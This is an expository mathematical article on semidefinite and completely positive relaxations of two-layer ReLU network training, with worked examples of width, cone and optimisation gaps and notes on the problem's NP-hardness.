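# Semidefinite relaxations of two-layer neural network training and their gap to gradient descent

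## What is being minimised, and what would a convex version tell us?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training it means choosing weights that make its outputs match a set of known examples, and the loss measures the mismatch. The simplest networks that can learn more than a linear relationship have two layers. Each neuron in the hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it, and the output layer adds up the results. Finding the best weights is hard even for these networks. In practice people use gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps until progress stops, but they usually don't know how far the final loss is above the lowest possible loss.

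A line of research that began in 2005 addresses this by rewriting training as a convex problem, for which an algorithm can prove that it has found the minimum. An exact rewriting exists for two-layer networks of ReLU neurons, but it is intractable in general. Standard software can solve a weakened version, called a semidefinite relaxation, and no network of any width can get below its optimal value. Where researchers have computed both, gradient descent stops some way above that value, and the gap has more than one possible cause.

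### The training problem

A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons computes

f(x) = Σ_j max(0, x·u_j) v_j, with j running from 1 to m.

The input x is a list of d numbers and the output a list of c numbers. Neuron j has input weights u_j and output weights v_j. The function max(0, z), the rectified linear unit or ReLU, lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero; a neuron is active on an input when x·u_j is positive. Given n training inputs, stacked as the rows of a matrix X, and the n desired outputs, stacked in Y, training means minimising

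‖f(X) − Y‖² + (γ/2) Σ_j (‖u_j‖² + ‖v_j‖²).

The first term is the squared loss, the sum of squared differences between outputs and targets. The second is weight decay, which penalises large weights with strength γ. *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever, 2024), the central work on the semidefinite relaxation of this problem, uses exactly this objective. Below, "loss" means the whole expression, including weight decay. It measures fit only on the training data, so a network with a lower loss may still predict worse on new inputs.

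The training loss can be non-convex even with one neuron and one training point. A function is convex when the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Suppose the input and target are both 1, and leave out weight decay for now, so that the loss is (max(0, u)·v − 1)², where u is the input weight and v the output weight. The loss is zero at u = 4, v = ¼ and at u = ¼, v = 4. Halfway between them, at u = v = 2⅛, the network outputs about 4.5 and the loss is about 12.4, so the graph is far above the line joining the two points. Zeger and Pilanci (2026), in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, trace the non-convexity of training to this product of input and output weights.

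The ReLU creates a second problem. Whenever u is negative, the neuron outputs zero and the loss is 1, and no small change to either weight alters the loss. Every such point is therefore a local minimum. The global minimum, the lowest loss anywhere, is 0. A local minimum that is not global is called spurious.

### Gradient descent carries no certificate

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly picks a random batch of training points and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch fastest. With weight decay put back into the example at γ = 0.1, the best weights are u = v = √0.95, with a loss of 0.0975. A run that starts with both weights positive reaches them. In a run that starts at u = −1, only the decay term contributes to the gradient, so both weights shrink towards zero, u never becomes positive, and the loss settles at 1. SGD uses only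 the gradient, which goes to zero in both runs, so it can't distinguish the two outcomes.

This happens in less contrived problems too. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) generated targets from a network of k neurons with perpendicular weight vectors, then trained a second network of the same size to reproduce them. They kept every output weight at 1 and used no weight decay. They gave a computer-assisted proof that spurious local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. To do this, they ran gradient descent until it stalled at a point with a clearly positive loss and upward curvature in every direction, then checked with guaranteed numerical precision that a true local minimum lay close by. They also started 1,000 runs for each network size, and the share that got stuck tended to grow with k. Adding one extra neuron to the trained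 network made stuck runs much rarer, and with two extra neurons they saw none at sizes up to 20. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) later gave a partial proof, showing that two added neurons remove several infinite families of symmetric spurious minima.

So width helps, at least in that setting, where the loss is an average over all Gaussian inputs instead of a sum over n given points. But Safran and Shamir could recognise a failed run only because they had built the targets from a network and therefore knew that the global minimum was zero. With real data and weight decay, nobody knows the minimum beforehand. Prakhya and colleagues ran SGD from five random starts for each configuration and kept the best result, which is sensible, but they say this doesn't guarantee finding the minimum. An SGD run does give an upper bound on the minimum, because the network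 it finds achieves that loss.

### Lower bounds by relaxation

To judge how close the upper bound is to the true minimum, we need a lower bound. The standard way to get one is relaxation, which keeps the objective and enlarges the set of allowed solutions. Every original solution is still allowed, so the minimum of the relaxed problem is a lower bound on the original minimum. If the relaxed problem is convex, every local minimum is global, and an algorithm may be able to find it.

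Suppose SGD reaches a loss of 9.5 and a relaxation has a minimum of 9.0. Then no network can have a loss more than 0.5 lower than the one SGD found. If the relaxation's minimum is 2.0 instead, the network may be poor, or the relaxation may have enlarged the allowed set so much that the bound is weak. The two values alone are not enough to tell which.

A two-variable problem shows how the enlarging works for the relaxations that matter here. Suppose we want to minimise 2ab over non-negative numbers a and b that satisfy a² + b² = 1. The minimum is 0, reached for example at a = 1, b = 0. A step called lifting replaces the vector w = (a, b) with the 2×2 matrix W = wwᵀ, whose entries are a², ab and b². The objective becomes twice the off-diagonal entry and the constraint becomes that the diagonal sums to 1, so both are linear in W. The only non-convex requirement left is that W equals wwᵀ for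 some w with no negative entries. A relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one, and the quality of the bound depends on which one it uses.

### Four cones of matrices

The candidates are four sets of symmetric matrices. Each is a convex cone, meaning that it contains all sums and non-negative multiples of its members. In the table, semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

| Cone | Condition on W | 2×2 example |
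|---|---|---|
| Positive semidefinite | uᵀWu ≥ 0 for every vector u | [1, −1; −1, 1], which is wwᵀ for w = (1, −1) |
| Copositive | uᵀWu ≥ 0 for every u with no negative entry | [0, 1; 1, 0], where uᵀWu = 2u₁u₂; it is not positive semidefinite, since u = (1, −1) gives −2 |
| Completely positive | W is a sum of terms wwᵀ in which no w has a negative entry | [2, 1; 1, 1], from w = (1, 1) and w = (1, 0) |
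| Doubly non-negative | W is positive semidefinite and has no negative entry | [2, 1; 1, 2] |

Completely positive matrices are doubly non-negative, doubly non-negative matrices are positive semidefinite, and positive semidefinite matrices are copositive. In the small problem above, allowing all positive semidefinite matrices includes [½, −½; −½, ½], and the minimum drops from 0 to −1, which is a valid but poor lower bound. Allowing only doubly non-negative matrices rules out negative entries and brings the minimum back to 0.

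The doubly non-negative example in the table is also completely positive, since it is the sum of wwᵀ for w = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same is true of every 2×2 doubly non-negative matrix [a, b; b, c]. If a > 0, the matrix is the sum of wwᵀ for w = (√a, b/√a) and w = (0, √(c − b²/a)). If a = 0, then b = 0 and the single vector w = (0, √c) is enough. The two cones coincide up to 4×4 matrices and differ from 5×5 on, as Unluturk, Padmanabhan and Natarajan (2026) note in *On Completely Positive and Semidefinite Programs for Moment Bounds on Maximum*.

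A doubly non-negative matrix is not completely positive if multiplying it entry by entry with some copositive matrix C and adding up the products gives a negative total. For a completely positive matrix, that total is a sum of terms wᵀCw in which w has no negative entries, so it cannot be negative. In *Construction of Exceptional Copositive Matrices*, Štrekelj and Zalar (2025) built doubly non-negative matrices of every size from 5×5 up that are not completely positive. They showed this using the Horn matrix, a 5×5 copositive matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1. In the lifted training problem, the block that has to be completely positive has 2n rows for n training points, so the difference between the cones can matter only when there are at least three training points.

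The larger cone is useful because it is easier to optimise over. Deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the matrix's size. A problem over the completely positive cone is therefore intractable even though it is convex. Checking whether a matrix is doubly non-negative only requires checking the signs of its eigenvalues and entries. Minimising over doubly non-negative matrices under linear constraints is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem over positive semidefinite matrices that interior-point methods solve in polynomial time under mild conditions.

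An SDP solver returns a matrix and two numbers. For the training problem, the matrix has 2n + c + d rows however many neurons the network has, so 25 training points with two inputs and five outputs give 57 rows. The first number is the objective value of that matrix. The second comes from the dual problem, a related maximisation whose value at any admissible point is at most the minimum of the original problem. Because a solver stops slightly short of the exact optimum, the first number can be a little above the true minimum of the SDP, so the dual value is the safe one to quote as a lower bound. Prakhya and colleagues computed it with the interior-point solver MOSEK. Extracting network weights from the matrix takes a further rounding step, and theirs is a heuristic without guarantees.

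### Three gaps between the bound and the trained network

Write F_SDP for the minimum of the semidefinite program, F_CP for the minimum of the completely positive program, F*_m for the loss of the best network with m neurons, and F_SGD for the loss that SGD reaches with m neurons. Then

F_SDP ≤ F_CP ≤ F*_m ≤ F_SGD.

The first inequality holds because the doubly non-negative cone contains the completely positive one. The second holds because every network, of any width, corresponds to an admissible matrix with the same objective value. A wider network can reproduce any narrower one by setting its extra weights to zero, so F*_m never rises as m grows, and it reaches F_CP at a finite critical width. The third holds because SGD cannot achieve a lower objective value than the best network.

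The difference F_SGD − F_SDP is the sum of the width gap F*_m − F_CP, the cone gap F_CP − F_SDP, and the optimisation gap F_SGD − F*_m. Experiments show only the total, and different gaps can produce the same total. In the earlier example with a single training point and γ = 0.1, F_SDP, F_CP and F*_1 all equal 0.0975. The run that began at u = −1 ended at a loss of 1, so the difference of 0.9025 is entirely an optimisation gap. A second example has the same γ and two training points, at 1 and −1, both with target 1. A neuron without a bias term can be active on only one of them, so the best single neuron has a loss of 1.0975. Two neurons fit both points at a loss of 0.195, which is also the value of F_CP and F_SDP. If SGD finds the best single neuron, the difference is again 0.9025, but it is entirely a width gap.

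For the same reason, as Prakhya and colleagues point out, the approximation ratio F_SDP / F_SGD reported in experiments is only a lower bound on the ratio of interest, F_SDP / F*_m. A low value may mean that the relaxation is weak or that SGD ended well above F*_m. The sections below cover the three gaps one at a time.

### Where the convex formulations came from

*Convex Neural Networks* (Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues, 2005) considers a network that contains every possible hidden neuron, so only the output weights must be learned, and the loss is convex in them. With the hinge loss, a common loss for classification, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 neurons, where n is the number of training points. The paper's algorithm inserts neurons one at a time, but each exact insertion is NP-hard when the neurons are hard thresholds. *Convex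 Two-Layer Modeling* (Aslan, Cheng and colleagues, 2013) relaxes a two-layer model with binary hidden units to a semidefinite problem. It replaces the hidden layer with the matrix of inner products between its outputs on different training points, then allows any positive semidefinite matrix with a fixed diagonal and no negative entries, which makes it a doubly non-negative relaxation. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014; journal version 2017) extends the infinite-width view to ReLU neurons and shows that n of them suffice to fit n points optimally. Bach also tried semidefinite relaxations of the insertion step, but found none strong enough for a provably polynomial-time algorithm. In 2020 Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen gave the first exact convex program of finite size for ReLU networks. As Zeger and Pilanci describe it, the program has a group of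 variables for each activation pattern, that is, each set of training points on which a single neuron can be active, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the rank of the data. A year later Arda Sahiner and colleagues linked networks with several outputs to copositive programs, still using activation patterns. Prakhya and colleagues replace the list of patterns with a single lifted matrix.

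## How does ReLU training become a convex program?

The training loss depends on the weights through a ReLU and through products of input and output weights. Prakhya and colleagues handle the ReLU by introducing extra variables and the products by lifting. Both steps are short, and most of the argument is devoted to showing that every feasible point of the lifted problem corresponds to a network.

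### Splitting the ReLU

For a neuron with input weights u, the vector Xu lists its weighted sums on the n training points. We can write Xu = α − β, where α and β have no negative entries. This split is not unique, since a weighted sum of 3 could be 3 − 0 or 5 − 2. Adding the constraint α·β = 0 makes it unique. The dot product is a sum of nonnegative terms α_iβ_i, so it is zero only if α_i or β_i is zero at every training point i. A weighted sum of 3 must then split as 3 − 0, and a weighted sum of −2 as 0 − 2. So α is exactly max(0, Xu), the neuron's outputs on the training points, and β contains the sizes of the negative weighted sums, which the ReLU sets to zero.

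Three conditions therefore replace the ReLU: α and β have no negative entry, α·β = 0, and Xu = α − β. The idea comes from *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022). Verification means proving that a trained network's outputs stay within set limits for every input in some region, so the weights are fixed and the inputs are unknown. The same split works in training, where the weights are unknown and the inputs are fixed, because the weighted sums are still linear in the unknowns.

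The variables for neuron j form one vector, λ_j = (α_j, β_j, u_j, v_j), of length p = 2n + d + c. Let M be the n × p matrix for which Mλ_j = Xu_j − α_j + β_j. A vector λ_j describes a ReLU neuron when its first 2n entries are non-negative, α_j·β_j = 0 and Mλ_j = 0.

### From m vectors to one matrix

The α·β condition is quadratic in λ_j, and so is the network's output, which multiplies α_j by v_j. Lifting turns both into linear expressions. Define

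Λ = Σ_j λ_jλ_jᵀ, with j running over all the neurons.

This symmetric p × p matrix divides into blocks according to the four parts of λ. Λ_αv denotes the block with the α rows and v columns, and the other blocks are named the same way. The trace of a square block is the sum of its diagonal entries.

| Block | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Λ_αv, size n × c | Σ_j α_jv_jᵀ | the network's outputs f(X) on the training points |
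| Λ_uu and Λ_vv | Σ_j u_ju_jᵀ and Σ_j v_jv_jᵀ | their traces are Σ‖u_j‖² and Σ‖v_j‖², the weight decay |
| Λ_αβ, size n × n | Σ_j α_jβ_jᵀ | its trace is Σ_j α_j·β_j, which the ReLU makes zero |
| the α and β rows and columns together, size 2n × 2n | Σ_j of the outer products of (α_j, β_j) | completely positive, since no α_j or β_j has a negative entry |

In terms of Λ the training objective is

‖Λ_αv − Y‖² + (γ/2)(trace Λ_uu + trace Λ_vv).

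The first term is the squared distance between some entries of Λ and fixed targets, so it is convex, and the weight decay is linear. The argument uses only the convexity of the squared loss, so Prakhya and colleagues extend their result to any convex loss. Adding a column of ones to X gives the neurons bias terms.

### One equation for all the neurons

The conditions α_j·β_j = 0 and Mλ_j = 0 apply to each neuron separately, but Λ holds only sums over neurons. A single equation on the sums is enough:

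trace Λ_αβ + trace(MΛMᵀ) = 0.

Substituting Λ = Σλ_jλ_jᵀ turns the left side into Σ_j (α_j·β_j + ‖Mλ_j‖²). If α_j and β_j have no negative entries, every term is non-negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. When the sum is zero, each neuron therefore obeys the ReLU and satisfies Xu_j = α_j − β_j. In verification, Brown and colleagues need two equations for each linear condition because the right-hand side can be non-zero, for example when a weighted sum must equal a bias. In the training problem the right-hand side is always zero, so the squared equation alone is enough.

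The test ‖Mλ‖² + α·β = 0 works only if α and β are non-negative. Take one training point at x = 1 and the vector with α = 1, β = −1 and u = 1. Then α − β is 2 while Xu is 1, so ‖Mλ‖² = 1. Since α·β = −1, the total is 0, and the vector passes the test even though it is not a neuron. In their appendix, Prakhya and colleagues justify merging the two traces on the grounds that Λ is positive semidefinite, but this guarantees only that trace(MΛMᵀ) is non-negative. To guarantee the same for the other trace, the α and β block must have no negative entries. Their theorem is unaffected because they require this block to be completely positive, which rules out negative entries.

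The completely positive program, which they call CP-NN, is then:

- minimise ‖Λ_αv − Y‖² + (γ/2)(trace Λ_uu + trace Λ_vv) over symmetric p × p matrices Λ,
- subject to trace Λ_αβ + trace(MΛMᵀ) = 0,
- with Λ positive semidefinite,
- and with the 2n × 2n block of Λ on α and β completely positive.

Complete positivity applies only to that block because activations must be nonnegative, while weights can have either sign. The rest of the program is linear except for the convex objective and the positive semidefinite condition, both of which standard solvers can handle.

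Every network gives an admissible Λ, so F_CP is a lower bound. To turn the bound into an equality, we must also show that every admissible Λ comes from a network.

### The factorisation lemma

It isn't obvious that ReLU training becomes a convex program, because a network needs a single split of Λ into vectors that include the weights and have non-negative activations. A positive semidefinite Λ always splits into a sum of terms λλᵀ, but the vectors λ may have negative activations. The completely positive block splits into non-negative vectors, but these contain only α and β, not the weights.

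The example with two training points from the previous section shows what can go wrong. The points are 1 and −1, both with target 1, and the best network has two neurons, one for each point. Apart from a common factor of √0.95, their vectors (α₁, α₂, β₁, β₂, u, v) are

(1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1).

Add them, subtract them, and divide both results by √2:

(1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2)/√2 and (1, −1, −1, 1, 2, 0)/√2.

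This new pair gives the same Λ, but neither vector is a neuron. One has non-zero activations although its input weight is zero, and α·β = 1. The other has a negative activation and α·β = −1, so the two violations cancel in the trace. All four vectors are eigenvectors of Λ with the same eigenvalue, so a numerical eigenvalue routine could return either pair, or any mixture of them.

A 45-degree rotation (with a reflection) connects the two pairs, and the lemma holds because a suitable rotation always exists. Suppose Λ is positive semidefinite with rank k, and its α and β block is completely positive with CP-rank K, the least number of non-negative vectors w needed to write the block as a sum of terms wwᵀ. Then Λ is a sum of R = max(k, K) terms λ_jλ_jᵀ in which the first 2n entries of every λ_j are non-negative. The proof has four steps.

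1. Write Λ = BBᵀ, where B has p rows and R columns, adding columns of zeros if k is smaller than R. The columns of B are candidate neurons, possibly with the wrong signs. Let C be the first 2n rows of B, so that CCᵀ is the α and β block.
2. Write the same block as DDᵀ, where D has 2n rows, R columns and no negative entry. This is possible because the block is completely positive.
3. Since CCᵀ = DDᵀ, any two rows of C have the same dot product as the corresponding two rows of D. The rows of C and the rows of D are therefore two sets of arrows with the same lengths and the same angles between them, and some rotation, perhaps with a reflection, carries one set onto the other. In symbols, D = CQ for an orthogonal matrix Q, which means QQᵀ is the identity.
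4. Apply the same rotation to all of B and set E = BQ. Then EEᵀ = BQQᵀBᵀ = Λ, and the first 2n rows of E are CQ = D, which has no negative entry. The columns of E are the vectors λ_j.

For the third step, we can construct Q by mapping each row of C to the matching row of D and extending the map to combinations of rows. Because the dot products agree, any combination of the rows of C has the same length as the same combination of the rows of D. The map therefore preserves lengths, and it is well defined because a combination that is zero for C is also zero for D. The two sets of rows span subspaces of equal dimension, so any length-preserving map between their orthogonal complements completes Q. Prakhya and colleagues begin their proof of this fact by asserting that the two sets of rows span the same subspace, which is not always true. For example, the single rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal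 lengths but span different lines. Their conclusion still holds because equal dot products are enough.

The lemma gives a factorization of any Λ that the program allows. Every α_j and β_j is non-negative, so the trace equation forces every λ_j to be a real neuron. The u_j and v_j then define a network with R neurons whose loss equals the objective value of Λ. This proves Theorem 1 of Prakhya and colleagues, which states that for given n, d and c there is a finite critical width, at most max(p, 2n² + n − 1), at and above which the best network's loss equals the optimal value of the program CP-NN.

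Earlier liftings needed only a weaker correspondence. *Copositive Programming* (Dür, 2010) surveys such results, including Samuel Burer's theorem that every quadratic problem with linear and yes-or-no constraints has an equivalent completely positive program. The lifted objective in those problems is linear, so it attains its minimum at an extreme point of the allowed set, meaning a point that is not a mixture of others. In the simplest cases it is therefore enough to check that every extreme point has the form xxᵀ for a single vector x. The squared loss in CP-NN is not linear, so its best Λ may not be an extreme point. In the two-point example, the best Λ is a sum of two neurons and is not extreme. Prakhya and colleagues therefore had to match the whole set of allowed matrices with the set of networks.

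The different objectives also change what the sum of vectors in a lifted matrix means. In verification, it is a weighted mixture of several runs of the same network on different inputs. In training, it is a sum over neurons, as is a two-layer network, so a mixture of several vectors is a valid solution if the network is wide enough to hold them all.

### One training point in full

The smallest case is the previous section's example, which has a single training point with x = 1 and y = 1, and γ = 0.1. Since n = d = c = 1, p = 4. For one neuron with positive weights, the loss is (uv − 1)² + (γ/2)(u² + v²). For a given product s = uv, the decay term is smallest when u = v, where it equals γs. The loss is then (s − 1)² + γs, and setting its derivative to zero gives s = 1 − γ/2 = 0.95. So u² = v² = 0.95, and the minimum loss is γ²/4 + γ(1 − γ/2) = γ − γ²/4 = 0.0975.

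The neuron is active, so α = u and β = 0, and λ = √0.95 · (1, 0, 1, 1). The lifted matrix is

| Λ | α | β | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| β | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| v | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Each constraint is easy to check by hand.

- The αβ entry is 0.
- M is the row (−1, 1, 1, 0), and MΛMᵀ is Λ_αα + Λ_ββ + Λ_uu − 2Λ_αβ − 2Λ_αu + 2Λ_βu = 0.95 + 0 + 0.95 − 0 − 1.9 + 0 = 0. The trace equation holds.
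- Λ is λλᵀ, so it is positive semidefinite.
- The α and β block is [0.95, 0; 0, 0], which is wwᵀ for w = (√0.95, 0), so it is completely positive.

The objective is (0.95 − 1)² + 0.05 · (0.95 + 0.95) = 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975, as it should be.

No other admissible matrix gives a lower objective. By the lemma, any such matrix is a sum over neurons with u = α − β and αβ = 0, so u² = α² + β² ≥ α². Each neuron therefore satisfies u² + v² ≥ α² + v² ≥ 2αv, and summing over neurons gives Λ_uu + Λ_vv ≥ 2Λ_αv. With s = Λ_αv, the objective is at least (s − 1)² + γs, whose minimum over s is again 0.0975, so extra neurons do not lower the objective for a single data point.

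In the bad run of the same example, gradient descent shrank both weights to zero and stalled. That network is the zero matrix in the lifted problem, and a descent method can no longer stall there. On the straight line from zero to the best Λ, the matrix is tΛ, with t going from 0 to 1, and the objective is (1 − 0.95t)² + 0.095t. The objective starts at 1 with a slope of −1.805 and falls all the way to 0.0975.

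Averaging two good networks also works better with their lifted matrices than with their weights. Without weight decay, the networks with weights (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both fit the point exactly, but the network halfway between them does not. Averaging their lifted matrices instead gives an αv entry of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so the loss is zero. The averaged matrix corresponds to a network with both neurons, each with its weights divided by √2. In general, averaging the matrices of two m-neuron networks produces the matrix of a network with up to 2m neurons. The set of lifted matrices is convex because it includes networks of every width, and restricting the program to m neurons would lose that convexity.

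### Infinitely many neurons

Prakhya and colleagues prove that even with a continuum of neurons, training has the same optimal value as CP-NN, for any input and output dimensions (Theorem 2). They describe such an infinitely wide network by a probability measure ν over pairs of weights (u, v). Its output is the average of max(0, x·u) v over ν, and its weight decay is γ/2 times the average of ‖u‖² + ‖v‖². A finite network with m neurons is the special case in which each neuron has probability 1/m and all its weights are multiplied by √m.

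The proof replaces the sum over neurons by an average, Λ = E[λλᵀ]. Each neuron in the measure gives an admissible matrix λλᵀ, and the admissible matrices form a closed convex set, so their average Λ is also admissible. By the factorisation lemma, Λ is then the matrix of some finite network. A finite network above the critical width can therefore produce any matrix that a continuum of neurons can, and the infinite problem has a solution with finitely many neurons.

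When written as an average over neurons, Λ is a moment matrix, whose entries are the average products of pairs of quantities. The entry of Λ_αα for training points i and k is large when the same neurons respond strongly to both points. Λ_uu holds the average products of input weights. For two sets of inputs X₀ and X₁, X₀Λ_uuX₁ᵀ is the average, over neurons, of the products of their weighted sums on the two sets. Prakhya and colleagues interpret this as an expected kernel, a measure of how similar the trained network makes two inputs. The kernel uses the weighted sums before the ReLU is applied, so comparing activations requires Λ_αα, which covers only the training points.

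Networks with different neurons can have the same second moments Λ and make different predictions on new inputs. For example, suppose there is one training point, x = (1, 0), and two networks of two neurons each. Network A has neurons u = (1, 1), v = 1 and u = (1, −1), v = 1. Network B has neurons u = (√2, 0), v = √2 and u = (0, √2), v = 0. The two networks have the same Λ, so they both output 2 on the training point and have the same weight decay. On the new input (0, 1), network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0. Neither network is optimal, but the example shows that equal training losses, which are all that Theorem 1 gives, don't determine predictions on new data.

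### Why the program does not grow with the network

The number of neurons m does not appear in CP-NN. Each neuron adds a term to the sum that defines Λ, but Λ remains a p × p matrix. Prakhya and colleagues suggest interpreting the width of a network as the CP-rank of Λ, the smallest number of terms needed to write it as such a sum.

The size depends on the data instead. Each training point adds two rows to Λ, one for α and one for β, and the number of entries grows with the square of the number of rows. For 1,000 images of handwritten digits, reduced to 20 input features and with 10 outputs, p is 2,030 and Λ has 4,120,900 entries. For the same task, a network with 300 hidden neurons has 9,000 weights. The lifted problem is therefore much larger than the original one unless the network is extremely wide.

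For linear networks, which have no ReLU, the width can now be restored to the convex program. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (Prakhya and Yurtsever, 2026) treats such networks of any depth, without weight decay. A linear network computes a single matrix whose rank is at most r, the size of its narrowest layer, so its lifted matrix W must also have rank at most r. This holds exactly when there is a second matrix W′ with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and trace r such that W(I − W′) = 0. Because this constraint is quadratic in the two unknown matrices, the paper lifts a second time, and the width then appears as a plain number in the constraints. The resulting lifted matrix has 1 + 3(d + c)² rows, or 148 for two inputs and five outputs, whatever the number of training points, because there are no activations to track. The construction is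 theoretical, since a classical method based on singular values already solves linear networks directly. The ReLU program has no comparable constraint for m, and its value matches a finite network only above the critical width.

### Convex and still NP-hard

A computer may not be able to find the minimum of a convex program quickly, because the set of allowed solutions can itself be hard to work with. Dür gives the example of finding the size of the largest clique in a graph, which is the largest group of vertices that are all joined to each other. This problem is NP-hard. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved that 1 divided by that size is the minimum of xᵀ(E − A)x over non-negative vectors x whose entries add up to 1, where E is the all-ones matrix and A has a 1 for every pair of joined vertices. For three vertices in a row, with two joined pairs, the largest clique has two vertices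 and the minimum is ½, at x = (½, ½, 0).

Lifting this problem replaces xxᵀ with a completely positive matrix whose entries add up to 1. The lifted problem has a linear objective, one linear equation and one cone constraint, and its minimum is still 1 divided by the clique size. It is therefore convex but NP-hard, and all of the difficulty comes from the cone constraint. Interior-point methods, the usual tool for convex problems, stay inside the allowed set by using a barrier function that rises steeply near its edge. Dür notes that such a function exists for the completely positive cone, but it can't be evaluated in polynomial time.

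At the time of that survey, researchers widely assumed that testing whether a matrix is completely positive was hard, but no one had written down a proof. Dickinson and Gijben (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Membership Problems for the Completely Positive Cone*, proved it by showing that a fast test would solve the stable set problem, which asks for a large set of vertices in a graph with no two joined. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even if the test allows for rounding errors by answering either way for matrices within a given tolerance of the cone's edge.

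The hardness of the cone doesn't settle whether CP-NN is hard, since CP-NN's matrices have a special structure. The program for linear networks also has a cone that is intractable in general, yet its own instances are easy. Better evidence comes from ReLU training itself. *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (Wang and Pilanci, 2023) studies two-layer networks with one output, weight decay and enough neurons that no width gap remains. It proves that, for the hinge loss, finding a network whose loss is within about 0.6 per cent of the minimum is NP-hard. CP-NN's derivation works for any convex loss, so it has a hinge-loss version. A polynomial-time method that solved that version and extracted the network would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

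Their proof also shows that the difficulty lies in checking the constraints of the dual problem. The dual puts a weight on each training point, and checking whether a set of weights is admissible requires finding the single neuron that responds most strongly to the weighted data. When all the labels are the same, this means choosing which training points the neuron should be active on. That choice has the same form as Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. For the general losses they consider, Wang and Pilanci need a condition on the dual function that the squared loss does not satisfy, so their theorem does not cover the exact objective used here. It is also a worst-case result. If points with the same label never have a negative dot product and points with different labels never have a positive one,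 two neurons are enough and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

*Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* (Sahiner et al., 2020) gives a copositive program for the squared loss with several outputs, using a separate cone of small d × d matrices for each activation pattern. Its cutting-plane algorithm solves the program in time of order nʳ, where r is the rank of the data matrix. This is n² for two-dimensional inputs, but grows exponentially when r increases with n. CP-NN instead has a single cone of 2n × 2n matrices, and the choice of pattern for every neuron is implicit in the requirement that the block be completely positive. Prakhya and colleagues relax that requirement to obtain their semidefinite program.

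## How wide must the network be for the convex value to be attained?

The width gap F*_m − F_CP is zero once m reaches the critical width, so we need to estimate that width to know whether a comparison at, say, 300 neurons includes a width gap.

### A network with one neuron too few

In the example with training points at 1 and −1, a neuron with a positive input weight u outputs uv at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. Both targets are 1 and γ is 0.1, so its loss is

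(uv − 1)² + 1 + 0.05(u² + v²).

The 1 in the middle is the error at x = −1, which the neuron cannot reduce. The other terms are the one-point problem from the previous section, whose minimum is 0.0975. The lowest loss for a single neuron with a positive input weight is therefore 1.0975, and by symmetry a neuron with a negative input weight does no better.

A network with two neurons, one for each point, has a loss of 2 × 0.0975 = 0.195. Adding neurons does not lower it. Each neuron is active on at most one point, so the neurons split into two groups, one per point, and the total loss is the sum of the groups' losses. The one-point calculation showed that a group of any size has a loss of at least 0.0975. So F_CP = 0.195, the critical width is 2, and a one-neuron network has a width gap of 0.9025.

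### Why a convex constraint cannot limit the width

Restricting CP-NN to m neurons would make it nonconvex, and a convex substitute can have too low a minimum, as the two-point example shows for m = 1. Let A and B be the lifted matrices of the two best single neurons, one for each training point. Each has a loss of 1.0975. A convex set that contains A and B also contains their average, the matrix of a two-neuron network that outputs 0.475 on each point. The loss of that network is 2 × 0.525² + 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.646. Any convex program over Λ that admits all one-neuron networks therefore has a minimum of at most 0.646, below the correct value of 1.0975.

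Such a program can do no better than CP-NN. Multiplying all the weights of a neuron by √t multiplies its matrix by t, so any positive multiple of a one-neuron matrix is also a one-neuron matrix. The matrix of a network with m neurons, Σ_j λ_jλ_jᵀ, is the average of the m one-neuron matrices mλ_jλ_jᵀ. The smallest convex set that contains every one-neuron matrix is therefore the whole admissible set of CP-NN. If the objective depends only on Λ, F_CP is the best lower bound that convex constraints can give, even for a single neuron.

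Narrow networks are also hard to train. Kim and Pilanci (2024) recall in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* that training a single ReLU neuron without weight decay is NP-hard, and note that extra width makes the problem easier even though it adds unknowns.

### Linear networks: restoring the width with a second lifting

Prakhya and Yurtsever's program for linear networks does include the width r of the narrowest layer, and it avoids the averaging problem through its second lifting.

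Suppose a linear network with one hidden neuron must reproduce the training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). A single neuron can only represent a map of rank 1. One optimal map reproduces (1, 0) and outputs zero on (0, 1), another does the reverse, and both have a squared loss of 1. The average of the two maps halves every input and has a squared loss of 0.5. A program that lifts once allows this average, so its minimum is too low. The second lifting adds variables for the products of entries of the first lifted matrix. The squared loss is quadratic in those entries, so it is linear in the new variables, and a mixture of the two optimal maps has the average of their losses, which is 1. Averaging therefore no longer lowers the minimum below the true one. The width r enters through two constraints whose right-hand sides are r and r².

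Recovering the network from a solution is harder. In the same example, the mixture is an optimal solution of the lifted program, but the map it contains is the average, which has rank 2 and is not a one-neuron network. Prakhya and Yurtsever state that an optimal solution contains the best map when that map is unique. Otherwise it contains an average of optimal maps, and recovering weights from it may require a decomposition that is intractable in general.

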